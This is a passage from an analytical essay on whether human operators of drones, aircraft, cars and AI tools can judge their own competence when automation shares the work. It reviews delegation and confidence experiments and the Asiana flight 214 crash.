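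But much of the change after the tutorial could be regression to the mean. In the luck model, people who misjudged their score on the first set were wrong by 1.3 questions on average, and would be wrong by 0.9 on a second set even without a tutorial. Lucky people would also score lower the second time and unlucky people higher, which is the pattern He and colleagues found. The two groups ended up with similar scores, at 55 and 51 percent.

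He and colleagues report that better self-assessment accounted for 59 percent of the overestimators' improvement in accuracy. This figure has a similar problem, because they calculated each person's error by subtracting the actual score from the estimated score. A higher actual score automatically reduces an overestimate, so improvements in accuracy and self-assessment would be correlated even if nobody's opinion of themselves had changed.

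A fairer test compares everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not. In that comparison, the tutorial had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second set. He and colleagues think the benefit to one group cancelled out the harm to the other, but the tutorial may instead have had little effect on either group. Researchers could find out by comparing overestimators who had the tutorial with those who did not, and doing the same for underestimators.

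### Confidence in more dangerous decisions

In Wheatcroft and colleagues' study of drone supervisors, confidence tracked accuracy less well as danger rose. The study measured confidence and accuracy separately for each decision. Participants watched a 33-minute recording of a simulated flight, which paused at each decision and gave them 45 seconds to choose one of three responses and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. One choice was always to leave the aircraft in control, and another was always to take over by hand. Two experts on uncrewed aircraft had verified the best response to each event.

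There were 15 people in each group, including a group with no experience of flying or gaming:

| Group | Decisions correct | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No flying or gaming experience | 64% | 7.0 |
| Video game players | 70% | 8.2 |
| Private pilots | 72% | 7.6 |
| Professional pilots | 75% | 8.6 |

The professional pilots and the gamers were significantly more confident than the inexperienced group, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in skill, so these results don't show that the pilots' extra confidence was unwarranted.

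The effect of danger is more informative, because every participant made decisions at all three levels. Accuracy fell from 73 percent on the least dangerous decisions to 62 percent on the most dangerous, while average confidence fell only from 8.1 to 7.5. If a rating of 8 means an 80 percent chance of being right, overconfidence grew from about 8 percentage points to about 13. The ratings were not probabilities, so these figures are rough. Still, the supervisors seem to have noticed that the dangerous decisions were harder without realising how much harder.

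Wheatcroft and colleagues conclude that video game players were less overconfident than the other groups. This conclusion seems to rest on the players' resolution, because their confidence kept tracking their accuracy as danger rose. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 12 points for the players and 11 for the professional pilots. Like Nadia, who could tell her good manoeuvres from the bad but rated them all too highly, a gamer might know which decisions are risky and still intervene too often.

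Confidence also varied with personality. More neurotic people were less confident (a correlation of −0.42) and more conscientious people were more confident (0.37), but none of the personality measures was significantly related to accuracy. So an employer who judges supervisors by how confident they sound may be judging their temperament.

The experiment offers little support for the idea that confident people are eager to take control, since all the groups were more confident when they left the aircraft in control. But the participants knew the flight was a recording, and a supervisor with a joystick and a real aircraft might act differently.

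### When taking over improves safety

Designers can't simply stop operators from intervening, because some interventions improve safety. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 real-world search missions lasting ten hours in total. A team of robots looked for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins that stood in for survivors, either on its own or with an operator who could direct it.

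With an operator, the robots found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events. For 70 percent of the mission time, the operators let the robots choose their own tasks while influencing their priorities. They intervened to send robots to promising areas and to guide them through places where the robots were prone to errors. In routine conditions, the robots did about as well alone.

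The robots and their operators came from a team that had tied for the top score in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in tunnels and caves. The operators probably had good reason to be confident, so the trials provide little evidence about people who overrate themselves. The trials also compared whole missions, and a mission can go better overall even if some takeovers during it cause damage.

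Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. Those operators could still have made the robots safer overall. Suppose some robots would have 20 failures on their own, and an operator prevents 15 of them but causes six new ones. The total falls by nearly half, to 11, even though the operator caused more than half of the failures that remain. To judge whether a particular operator should take over less often, an employer would also need to know how many failures that person prevented.

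Confidence in the machine can also lead people to fly riskily. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) describes an experiment in which people landed a drone with and without an automated assistant. As their confidence in the assistant grew, they flew faster and descended more aggressively, and some said they became "reckless". The average landing error rose from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed landings with the assistant happened in a person's last four attempts. People improved with practice when they flew without the assistant.

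Five failures alone are too few to show much, but the larger landing errors support the same conclusion. Someone who saw only a fast, steep descent might conclude that the pilot overestimated their own skill, when the pilot was counting on the assistant to correct their mistakes.

### Accidents blamed on overconfidence

Investigators sometimes name overconfidence as a cause of accidents. Cummings and colleagues cite two news reports of this. In 2017, *Air Force Times* reported that investigators had attributed the crash of a Reaper, a large military drone, in Afghanistan to the pilot's "overconfidence". In 2020, the news agency AFP reported a similar finding about the pilot in a deadly airliner crash in Pakistan.

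These verdicts show that accident investigators consider overconfidence a plausible cause, whether the pilot is on board or remote. They are much weaker evidence of how often it causes accidents. Continuing a difficult approach may seem decisive if the pilot lands safely but overconfident if the pilot crashes. Unless the pilot said beforehand how confident they were, an investigator has to infer that confidence from the pilot's actions, so the case can't count as independent evidence that the confidence led to those actions.

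Pilots can also end up beyond their competence without overrating themselves. Wheatcroft and colleagues discuss the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which three highly trained pilots failed to recognise a stall, partly because of the information the aircraft's systems gave them. Recognising a stall is a basic skill that pilots learn at the start of their training. The pilots' competence fell short in those conditions, but that does not mean they chose to take on a task because they overestimated their skill.

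Hindsight could inflate the number of crashes blamed on overconfidence. In a made-up example, 1,000 pilots each fly a difficult approach manually. Of these pilots, 200 are overconfident and 2 percent of them crash, while 1 percent of the other 800 crash. That makes four crashes by overconfident pilots and eight by the rest. If investigators who know the outcome also see overconfidence in half of those eight, they will blame it for eight of the 12 crashes. But if accurate self-assessment reduced the overconfident pilots' crash rate to 1 percent, it would prevent only two of the 12.

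Airlines and drone operators could get a better estimate by recording pilots' confidence before difficult manoeuvres, including the many that end safely. Those records would also help test the second half of premise 4, that nothing else catches an unsafe choice. When a colleague objects or a software limit stops the drone short of a column, there is usually no crash to investigate, so accident reports mostly cover cases in which every other safeguard failed.

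## Deferring to the machine when one should not

Operators can also cause harm by failing to override the machine. An inspector may see what looks like a crack in a joint but accept a program's assessment that the joint is sound, or may let a drone continue along its route as it drifts towards a column. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

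Premise 4 covers these errors only when they come from a false belief about one's own competence. For example, an operator might underrate their own skill, or overrate their ability to monitor the machine and step in. But operators also defer because they are busy or tired, because everyone at their company does, or because they think too highly of the machine. In those cases, correcting their opinion of themselves would do little to prevent the error.

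Accepting wrong advice isn't always a mistake. Suppose a program judges 90 of every 100 photographs correctly and an inspector judges 80 correctly, their errors are independent, and she can't tell which of the program's verdicts are wrong. If she accepts them all, she gets eight photographs wrong that she would have judged correctly on her own, and 18 right that she would have misjudged. A researcher who counted only the wrong advice she accepted would record eight cases of over-reliance, though the inspector had no better policy available.

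### Underrating one's own judgement

To show that underconfidence makes people accept wrong advice, an experiment has to measure their skill, self-confidence and trust in the machine separately. Participants should also rate their self-confidence before they see the advice, because a later rating would partly reflect the machine's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment in which users' self-confidence moved towards the confidence that an AI system expressed.

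Wiczorek and Meyer's product-sorting experiment meets these conditions. The students with the worse adviser did worse than they had alone, although they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Correct decisions earned them entries in a cash lottery, so they had a reason to ignore bad advice. Half of them also received feedback after every decision, but this did not affect their accuracy. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, since everyone worked alone first and no group sorted the later products unaided. But the students also shifted their decisions towards the adviser's advice, while their average trust in it fell from 2.5 to about 2.3 out of 5.

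Underconfidence is a poor explanation for why these students deferred, because they had correctly judged the adviser to be worse than themselves. The logic experiment by He and colleagues doesn't support that explanation either. In it, people who underestimated their scores kept their right answers against wrong advice more often than people who overestimated them, although luck could have produced that pattern.

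In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined an experiment with a quantitative model of how good and bad experiences change people's confidence in an AI system and in themselves. Whether people accepted the AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not on their confidence in the AI. People often wrongly blamed themselves, which led to a vicious cycle of relying on an AI that performed badly.

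In a made-up example, an inspector judges about 80 percent of photographs correctly and her program about 60 percent. Out of 100 photographs, she judges 50 herself and makes ten mistakes, and accepts the program's verdict on the other 50, of which 20 are wrong. She blames herself for half of those 20, perhaps because she thinks she should have caught them. By her count she has made 20 mistakes and the program ten, so she estimates her own accuracy at 60 percent and the program's at 80 percent, the reverse of their actual rates. If she then lets the program judge every photograph, she gets no more evidence about her own judgement, and the overall success rate falls from 70 percent to 60.

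Accurate self-assessment would prevent this. But she would have to know which mistakes were hers, which is harder than counting mistakes.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about what leads people to accept a machine's advice. Wiczorek and Meyer found an effect of trust but none of self-confidence, Chong and colleagues found the opposite, and Biswas and colleagues found effects of both, with belief in the AI's accuracy mattering more. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes research on tools such as automated reminders and study notes, in which people also weigh both kinds of confidence. One speculative explanation for the conflicting results is that people may rely on their opinion of themselves when their opinion of the machine keeps changing. Wiczorek and Meyer's advisers had fixed success rates, while Chong and colleagues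 studied changing experiences.

### Overrating the machine

An operator who judges their own competence perfectly can still defer wrongly if they are slow to notice how often the machine errs. Biswas and colleagues compared how people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy with how an ideal statistician would revise them. People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

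The comparison uses a standard model in which a prior opinion counts as a number of imagined past results. Suppose an inspector believes that a program is right 90 percent of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it judge ten cases and get nine right. She then watches it judge ten photographs and get three right. Adding the real results to the imagined ones gives 12 successes in 20, so she should lower her estimate to 60 percent. If she moves only half as far, she lowers it to 75 percent.

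If the operator is right 70 percent of the time and knows it, the full revision would lead her to take the work back, but the half revision leaves her deferring to a program that may be right only 30 percent of the time. Better self-knowledge can't help her, because she already knows how accurate she is.

### Counting on being able to step in

Overestimating how well one monitors the machine is a clearer failure of self-knowledge, and it can do more harm because the operator is the safeguard. In the earlier monitoring example, this overestimate doubled the number of failures.

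People can easily overestimate how well they catch a machine's mistakes, even if they aren't vain. Imagine a driver who notices 90 percent of her car's mistakes when she is watching the road and 40 percent when she is looking at her phone. If she looks at her phone half of the time, she notices 65 percent overall. But if asked how many she notices, she may think only of the times she is watching the road and answer 90 percent. Her overestimate may also cause her to miss more mistakes, since she might put the phone away if she knew how many she was missing.

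Self-confidence in monitoring is distinct from trust in the car, and *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how the two relate from moment to moment. A driver may think the car is unreliable but use it anyway because she is sure she will catch its mistakes. Learning that she catches only 65 percent of them would give her a reason to stop using it. A driver who trusts the car completely might see no reason to care about that figure, because she doesn't expect to have to step in.

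Operators' beliefs about whether they would take over in time are hard to test because the failure has to be a surprise. A researcher can ask drivers how likely they are to take over in time, then make the automation fail without warning. After the first failure, though, the drivers expect another and watch more closely, so each provides only one good result. If 100 drivers put their chances at 90 percent on average and 65 take over in time, the group is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The result does not show which drivers were overconfident, because a single success or failure does not establish how likely a driver was to succeed.

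Pilots may not get this information from their employer or regulator either. According to the Daily Herald, a report faulted the US Federal Aviation Administration for lacking a sufficient process to assess how well pilots monitor automation and fly manually. Only two of the nine airlines visited for the report had analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot.

If the driver learned her true rate, she could drive the car herself or watch it more closely. Watching more closely might be hard to keep up, because people don't usually decide to let their attention drift. People who know they are poor monitors probably benefit most from that knowledge when they use it to make a decision in advance, such as leaving the phone in a bag.

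### Too much to do

Operators also defer when they know they would do better themselves. Suppose an inspector has an hour to deal with 100 doubtful photographs. She is right 95 percent of the time if she spends two minutes on each, and her program is right 85 percent of the time. She can check only 30, so she accepts the program's answer on the other 70, and 88 percent of the final answers are right. She has judged herself and the program correctly, so to do better she needs more time or a way to pick out the photographs that the program is likely to get wrong.

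*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) discusses research in which a high workload led people to use automation even when they didn't trust it. That fits Ranes and colleagues' finding that Army aviators reported a higher workload when they accepted a prompt to delegate. Rebensky and colleagues also note that operators may neglect to monitor autonomous vehicles while busy with an unrelated task. An operator could therefore monitor well in a quiet test but poorly on the job, and would overestimate their own ability if they judged it by the test.

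Habit can have a similar effect. An inspector who always lets the drone fly itself may never ask whether she or the drone would do better at today's joint, in which case her opinion of her own flying doesn't affect her choice.

### Asiana flight 214

An airliner crash at San Francisco in 2013 involved several of these causes. On 6 July, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

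A trainee captain, new to the 777, was flying. An experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor sat beside him, and a relief first officer observed. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew flew a visual approach. According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), which reports a presentation by two of the investigators, the trainee had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope outside a simulator.

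The approach went wrong in five steps:

1. Air traffic control told the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly, and the aircraft was well above the correct path at that point.
2. To descend faster, the trainee selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so it began to climb.
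3. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which had been controlling the speed, into a "hold" mode in which it no longer did so. None of the three pilots noticed.
4. At 500 feet, the speed was correct but had been falling rapidly, the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing and gone around for another attempt.
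5. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They began to go around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The pilots were relying on an autothrottle that was not controlling the plane's speed. The trainee, who had taken over most of the flying by hand, had unintentionally stopped it from doing so. According to Rosenkrans, the instructor failed to notice the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee for at least 24.

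The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy means that people look less at things they believe are under control. As quoted by Informa Markets, the NTSB cited research showing that operators who trust a highly reliable system often become complacent about it when manual tasks compete for their attention.

The trainee had also doubted his own ability. According to KQED, he told investigators that he had been "very concerned" about the visual approach, but that everyone else had been doing it, so he "could not say he could not". The Associated Press' *San Francisco crash highlights cockpit culture flaws* (2013) reports that he kept his fears from the crew because he didn't want to fail his training mission and embarrass himself. CBS News reports that he was also worried about his unfamiliarity with the 777's automation and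 admitted he had not studied it well enough.

The trainee's doubts seem to have been justified. Slides from an NTSB board meeting describe him as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. Asiana's chief 777 pilot told a hearing that he could not explain the trainee's stress, and emphasised the trainee's nearly 10,000 hours of flying experience. The trainee seems to have judged his own skills more accurately than his airline did. People may exaggerate earlier doubts after a crash, but the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash* reports that other pilots in the cockpit also said he had appeared nervous.

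Better self-knowledge would probably have done little at most of the points where the crew could have changed the outcome:

| What went wrong | Main explanation | Whether better self-knowledge would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee flew the approach without voicing his doubts | He feared failure and embarrassment | No. He already doubted himself and needed to be able to say so |
| He stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed without realising it | He misunderstood a complicated system that the manuals and training described inadequately | Probably not. He knew that his knowledge was weak, but not which belief was false |
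| Nobody noticed the falling speed in time | Expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation | Possibly, if the pilots had overrated their monitoring, but the NTSB does not list this as a cause |
| The crew went around too late | Surprise, poor communication and confusion over who should start the go-around | Probably not. They needed to know who would decide |

If the trainee had spoken up, the crew could have used more automation. Rosenkrans reports that the aircraft could display a computed descent path and that the autopilot could have followed it. Accurate doubt about his manual flying could therefore have led the crew to delegate sensibly.

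The trainee who made the autothrottle error could have rated his overall grasp of the automation accurately, say at 70 percent, without knowing that the missing 30 percent included the autothrottle. He believed that it would keep the aircraft above a minimum speed, but that feature did not work in hold mode. According to Rosenkrans, a ground instructor said the trainee was among the students who had been warned about such exceptions. A pilot in his position can ask for help with the automation in general, but is unlikely to ask about something he feels sure of.

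Asiana's habits also affected how well the pilot could fly by hand. According to Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, the airline allowed some manual flying, but its pilots almost always kept the autopilot and autothrottle on. The NTSB thought that if he had flown manually more during training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

Premise 4 also requires that nothing else catches the mistake. Flight 214's safeguards included an instructor, an observer, a rule about unstable approaches and a low-speed warning, but the warning's makers had designed it for cruising flight, not landing. If the switches for both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed and held it at 137 knots.

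Having three pilots gave less protection than three independent checks would have. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of three people independently missed a falling speed one time in ten, all three would miss it once in 1,000 approaches. If they all wrongly believed that the autothrottle was holding the speed, and each then missed the fall six times in ten, all three would miss it about 22 percent of the time. Rosenkrans reports that the crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The investigators found gaps in other Asiana pilots' understanding of the autothrottle too, so a different trainee might have made the same mistake.

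### Deferring to avoid blame

An operator can reasonably defer to a machine whose judgement is worse than their own if their employer will blame them more for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly following it. A manager may accept "the software cleared it", but not "I thought I knew better", as an explanation for a mistake.

Suppose an inspector and a program disagree about whether a photograph shows a crack, so that exactly one of them is right. Let p be the chance that it is the inspector. If she cares only about blame, she should override the program when:

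**p > blame for a wrong override / (blame for a wrong override + blame for wrong deference)**

Suppose a wrong override brings an inspector four times as much blame as a wrong deference. She then minimizes blame by overriding the machine only when she is more than 80 percent likely to be right. If she knows she is right in 75 percent of disagreements, she will defer every time. Over 100 disagreements, she will make 75 mistakes instead of 25, but if each wrong deference brings one unit of blame, she will receive 75 units instead of 100.

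The inspector knows exactly how often she is right, but this doesn't prevent any mistakes. Better self-knowledge would matter if she were right 90 percent of the time but thought it was 75, because correcting her estimate would take her past the threshold for overriding the program. If her employer blamed her equally for wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring, the threshold would fall to 50 percent, and an inspector who is right 75 percent of the time would override the program even though her self-knowledge hadn't changed.

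There is some evidence that people use advice to share responsibility. In a study that Wiczorek and Meyer discuss, participants accepted more advice from other people when the task was important, and the researchers explained this as a way of sharing responsibility. But people might also want a second opinion more when a mistake would be serious, whether or not they fear blame.

A critic could reply that such a choice is reasonable only for the operator. Missed cracks endanger the people who drive over the bridge, and they would not accept the inspector's career as a reason for 50 extra mistakes. That is a good reason to call her choice wrong, but it doesn't make the choice a failure of self-knowledge.

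Deferring may also fail to protect the operator from blame. Rebensky and colleagues write that responsibility for mistakes in military operations will probably rest with the human operator. AOPA reports that, after the Asiana crash, the NTSB's acting chairman said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". An operator who expects criticism after any accident gains little by deferring. The incentive to defer is probably stronger in routine work such as sorting photographs, where a manager may question each override but never look at the machine's verdicts that the inspector accepted.

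The trainee on Flight 214 was afraid to admit that he might not be able to land without the usual guidance, rather than afraid of being blamed for overriding a machine. Rosenkrans reports that the trainee also expected to fail the training flight if the lights beside the runway showed that he was far too low. Trainees who could ask the instructor to fly the approach without failing the flight would have less reason to hide a doubt that might be correct.

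## Whether operators can judge their own competence when a machine shares the work

The trainee on Flight 214 had good reason to doubt his flying, so operators can sometimes judge their own competence accurately. But Premise 5 requires that operators in general can do so while a machine performs part of the task. Sharing the work makes this harder because the joint result hides each party's contribution, the operator's skill can fade, and the operator rarely finds out what they would have done alone.

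### How shared work hides an operator's skill

Suppose a drone corrects some of an inspector's mistakes while she flies it. Let h be her success rate without help and c the share of her failures that the drone corrects:

**joint success = h + (1 − h) × c**

If the drone corrects 80 percent of failures, an inspector who would succeed 60 percent of the time alone succeeds 92 percent of the time with the drone. One who would succeed 90 percent of the time alone reaches 98 percent, so a 30-point difference in skill becomes a six-point difference in results. The weaker inspector could calculate her own success rate from the 92 percent, but only if she knew how much the drone corrects. If she thinks it corrects half of her failures, she will estimate her own success rate at 84 percent.

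A self-assessment can also go out of date. A pilot might succeed at 90 percent of difficult manoeuvres, then start leaving nearly all of them to a machine that succeeds at 80 percent. If her success rate falls by one percentage point a month, it will equal the machine's after ten months and drop to 70 percent after 20. Like the expert who had switched to waypoints, she may still put her success rate at 90 percent.

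Some evidence from education suggests that people do worse alone after working with AI. Koch describes a field experiment in which 994 students used tutoring systems based on GPT-4. One system raised students' performance by 48 percent while they used it, but they later did 17 percent worse than a control group without it. Another, which made students explain their reasoning before it revealed answers, did much less harm. The students probably failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they had, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a trained pilot's skills decline. But for both students and pilots, recent results achieved with the machine are a bad guide to what they can do without it.

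Operators who choose their own tasks also see a biased sample of their work. An inspector might fly a drone by hand in calm air and let it fly itself on gusty days. A 95 percent success rate in her log would then be accurate for calm air but wouldn't measure how well she flies in gusts. The World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us look smart?* similarly argues that students make no errors to learn from when AI solves a problem for them.

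### People who delegated photographs to an AI

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested whether people know which cases to hand over to the machine. This account follows the 2019 manuscript version.

Each participant classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing one of ten labels for each. The AI was an image classifier that labeled 77 of the same photographs correctly. Some participants worked alone, while others could hand any photograph to the AI. The second group knew how accurate the AI was overall but did not see its answers. They earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it came from them or the AI.

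| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone (149 participants) | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI (154 participants) | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people (146 participants) | 87.0% |

The 2.4-point difference between people who could delegate and people who worked alone was small enough to be due to chance. Those who could delegate would have done better, on average, if they had delegated everything.

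The AI gave each photograph a score that can be read as its chance of being right, and these scores were accurate on average. If the score was below 71.7 percent, the average success rate of people working alone, the AI delegated the photograph to a person. This rule came close to the best possible result of 89.9 percent, which would require giving every photograph to a person or AI that could classify it.

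The researchers simulated this last arrangement after the experiment. The 146 people had each classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers counted a person's answer only where the AI's rule required it. People might work differently if they received only the photographs that were hard for the AI. Still, all but three of the 146 pairs did at least as well as the AI alone, so even people who were poor at the task helped.

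People who could delegate made reasonable choices about the easier photographs. They delegated about 18 percent of the photographs that 70 percent of people could classify, and about 2 percent of those that everyone could classify. But for harder photographs, the rate stayed at about 18 percent, even when only 20 percent of people could classify them.

In a second study, 453 new participants also rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. Another was advised to keep only the photographs they rated 4 and delegate the rest. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

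| Group | Photographs delegated | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Only the group with the enforced rule did significantly better than the free-choice group, and even that group did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations for why people delegated badly. They ruled out unwillingness to use the AI, because people consistently handed over the photographs they felt unsure about and delegated more than twice as often once they had a rule. They also ruled out the lack of a good rule as the main cause, because having one helped only a little. They concluded that people lacked metaknowledge, meaning that they could not assess their own capabilities correctly.

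### How little the participants knew about themselves

The certainty ratings support this explanation for the hard photographs. If people had perfect insight, giving a 4 when right and a 1 when wrong, their average certainty would be 1.5 points higher for a photograph that 70 percent of people get right than for one that 20 percent get right. In the free-choice group, it was only about 0.1 points higher. For the easier photographs, certainty rose with accuracy about as steeply as it would with perfect insight. People could tell easy photographs from hard ones, but had little idea which of the hard ones they would get right.

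The participants' confidence did have some resolution, in that they were right more often when they were more certain. When the free-choice group kept a photograph and rated their certainty at 1, they were right 43 percent of the time. This rose to 52 percent at a rating of 2, 68 percent at 3 and 87 percent at 4. An inspector whose ratings were this informative could use them to decide which photographs needed a second look.

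Delegation may also have gained so little because of the AI's own weaknesses. The group with the enforced rule kept about two thirds of the photographs. If they classified 87 percent of these correctly, as the free-choice group did when it was certain, the AI must have been right on only about 59 percent of the rest for overall accuracy to be 77.5 percent. Many of the photographs that people found hard were probably hard for the AI too, in which case handing them over would gain little even for people who knew exactly how good they were. This estimate is rough and may be too low, because Fügener and colleagues suspect that some people claimed to be certain in order to keep a photograph. If so, people were less accurate on the photographs they kept, and the AI was right on more than 59 percent of the others.

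Feedback made no detectable difference. In a third study, with 289 people, half saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every photograph. This group got 54.4 percent right, compared with 53.4 percent for those without feedback, and both groups delegated about 12 percent of the time. The feedback group's certainty was also no better at distinguishing hard photographs from easy ones.

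This result is weak evidence against feedback in general. The study ran during the pandemic, when online participants were more careless, according to Fügener and colleagues. Half of the participants delegated at most one photograph in 100, and the worst got seven right, fewer than they could expect from guessing. Learning that you confused two breeds of dog also may not help you judge your answer about the next photograph, which could show a boat. A pilot who practises the same landing 100 times gets more relevant feedback.

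The people in these experiments were also amateurs with no training in the task. Professionals might judge their own competence better, but Fügener and colleagues cite research on physicians' training in which experts could be worse at judging themselves than beginners, and other work in which task experience improved this self-knowledge only slightly.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

People who share work with an AI can misjudge how well they do overall, as well as which cases to hand over. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test. In the first of two studies, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT on every problem. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. People in Jansen and colleagues' study, who had worked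 on the same problems without AI, averaged 9.5.

The second study is a better test of whether AI affects self-assessment, because it included its own group without AI and offered a small bonus for accurate estimates:

| | Without AI (207 people) | With ChatGPT (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated number right | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

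ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 and estimates by 3.5, so people in this study overestimated themselves about as much without it as with it. That result doesn't support the claim in the title of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study supports it more. In a statistical model, the upward bias was larger with ChatGPT than among the people Jansen and colleagues had tested, although the two groups took part in different experiments several years apart.

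The first study also asked participants how many problems they would get right without AI. Their average estimate was 11.6 before they started and still 11.6 after they had worked through all 20 problems with ChatGPT, which took about 40 minutes. This estimate was about two more than unaided people had scored in the earlier study. Using ChatGPT for every problem had given participants little evidence about how they would do without it.

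They overrated ChatGPT by more. After the task, they thought it would have got 17.7 right on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. They may therefore have overestimated the joint score largely because they overestimated the machine.

Despite these errors, the participants would have been right about whether to delegate the whole test. They thought ChatGPT would beat them by about six problems, and the actual gap was about four. They overrated both themselves and ChatGPT, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

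They were much worse at judging individual answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and for 36 of the 246 people it did not separate them at all. About 59 percent said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Their confidence in an answer probably reflected mostly their confidence in ChatGPT.

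People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in these errors. The other two kinds of AI literacy in the study, critical appraisal and practical use, did not correlate significantly with the size of the overestimate. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small. The literacy scores were also self-reported, so people who think highly of themselves in general might both claim more knowledge and expect a higher score.

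Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. The lowest scorers still overestimated themselves by 4.5 problems on average, and the highest scorers by only 1.7, but in the model a general upward bias was enough to explain this difference. There were signs that low scorers had less insight into their performance only among people who worked without AI. One possible reason is that ChatGPT brought scores closer together, so a low score with AI may reflect bad luck or careless copying more than a lack of logical skill.

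### Koch's argument about confidence and skill

Koch argues that AI detaches people's confidence from their competence. The paper reviews other people's experiments and contains no new data. In outline, the argument is:

1. AI improves what people produce faster than it improves what they understand.
2. People judge their own ability partly by what they produce.
3. Their opinion of themselves therefore rises when their understanding has not, and their calibration gets worse.

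Koch supports the second step with experiments on how AI affects confidence. In one, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and the change persisted after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced the change but did not remove it.

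The steady estimate of 11.6 counts against the second step. ChatGPT had helped people solve about 3.5 more problems, so if they had judged themselves by the result, their estimate of what they could do alone should have risen. Koch could reply that the question told people to separate their own ability from ChatGPT's, and that 40 minutes is a short time. Someone who has written reports with AI for two years, without being asked to make that separation, may no longer make it.

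Koch expects the problem to be smaller for people who have expertise or get independent feedback. He acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from test questions, tutoring and surveys of office workers. Flying may be different because a poor landing is easier to recognize than an error in a fluent paragraph. Monitoring is closer to office work because mistakes often go unseen.

Some advice on using AI takes accurate self-assessment for granted. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, propose that people begin by asking what they know about a task, and then put it in one of four categories:

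- **Substitute:** they could not do it even with expert help, but AI can.
- **Complement:** they could do it alone and can check the AI's work.
- **Aid:** they know part of it, and AI can supply the rest.
- **Non-negotiable:** it needs guidance from another person, as in mentoring or an ethical review.

A person who overrates their own knowledge will classify some "aid" tasks as "complement" and then rely on checks they can't perform. Tsim and Gutoreva cite Fernandes and colleagues as evidence that AI distorts people's judgement of their own thinking. This is a reason to doubt that people can carry out the first step unaided.

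### Confidence in a maritime surveillance task

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to an operator's work than logic problems or photographs of dogs are. Thirty-five people, mostly students, watched a simulated map and classified ships and other contacts as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting warning signs, such as a tracking signal that was off. Each 12-minute scenario had 30 contacts, whose warning signs changed over time.

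The participants had no help from AI, which the researchers plan to add in later experiments. The results therefore show how well people judge themselves when no machine shares the work.

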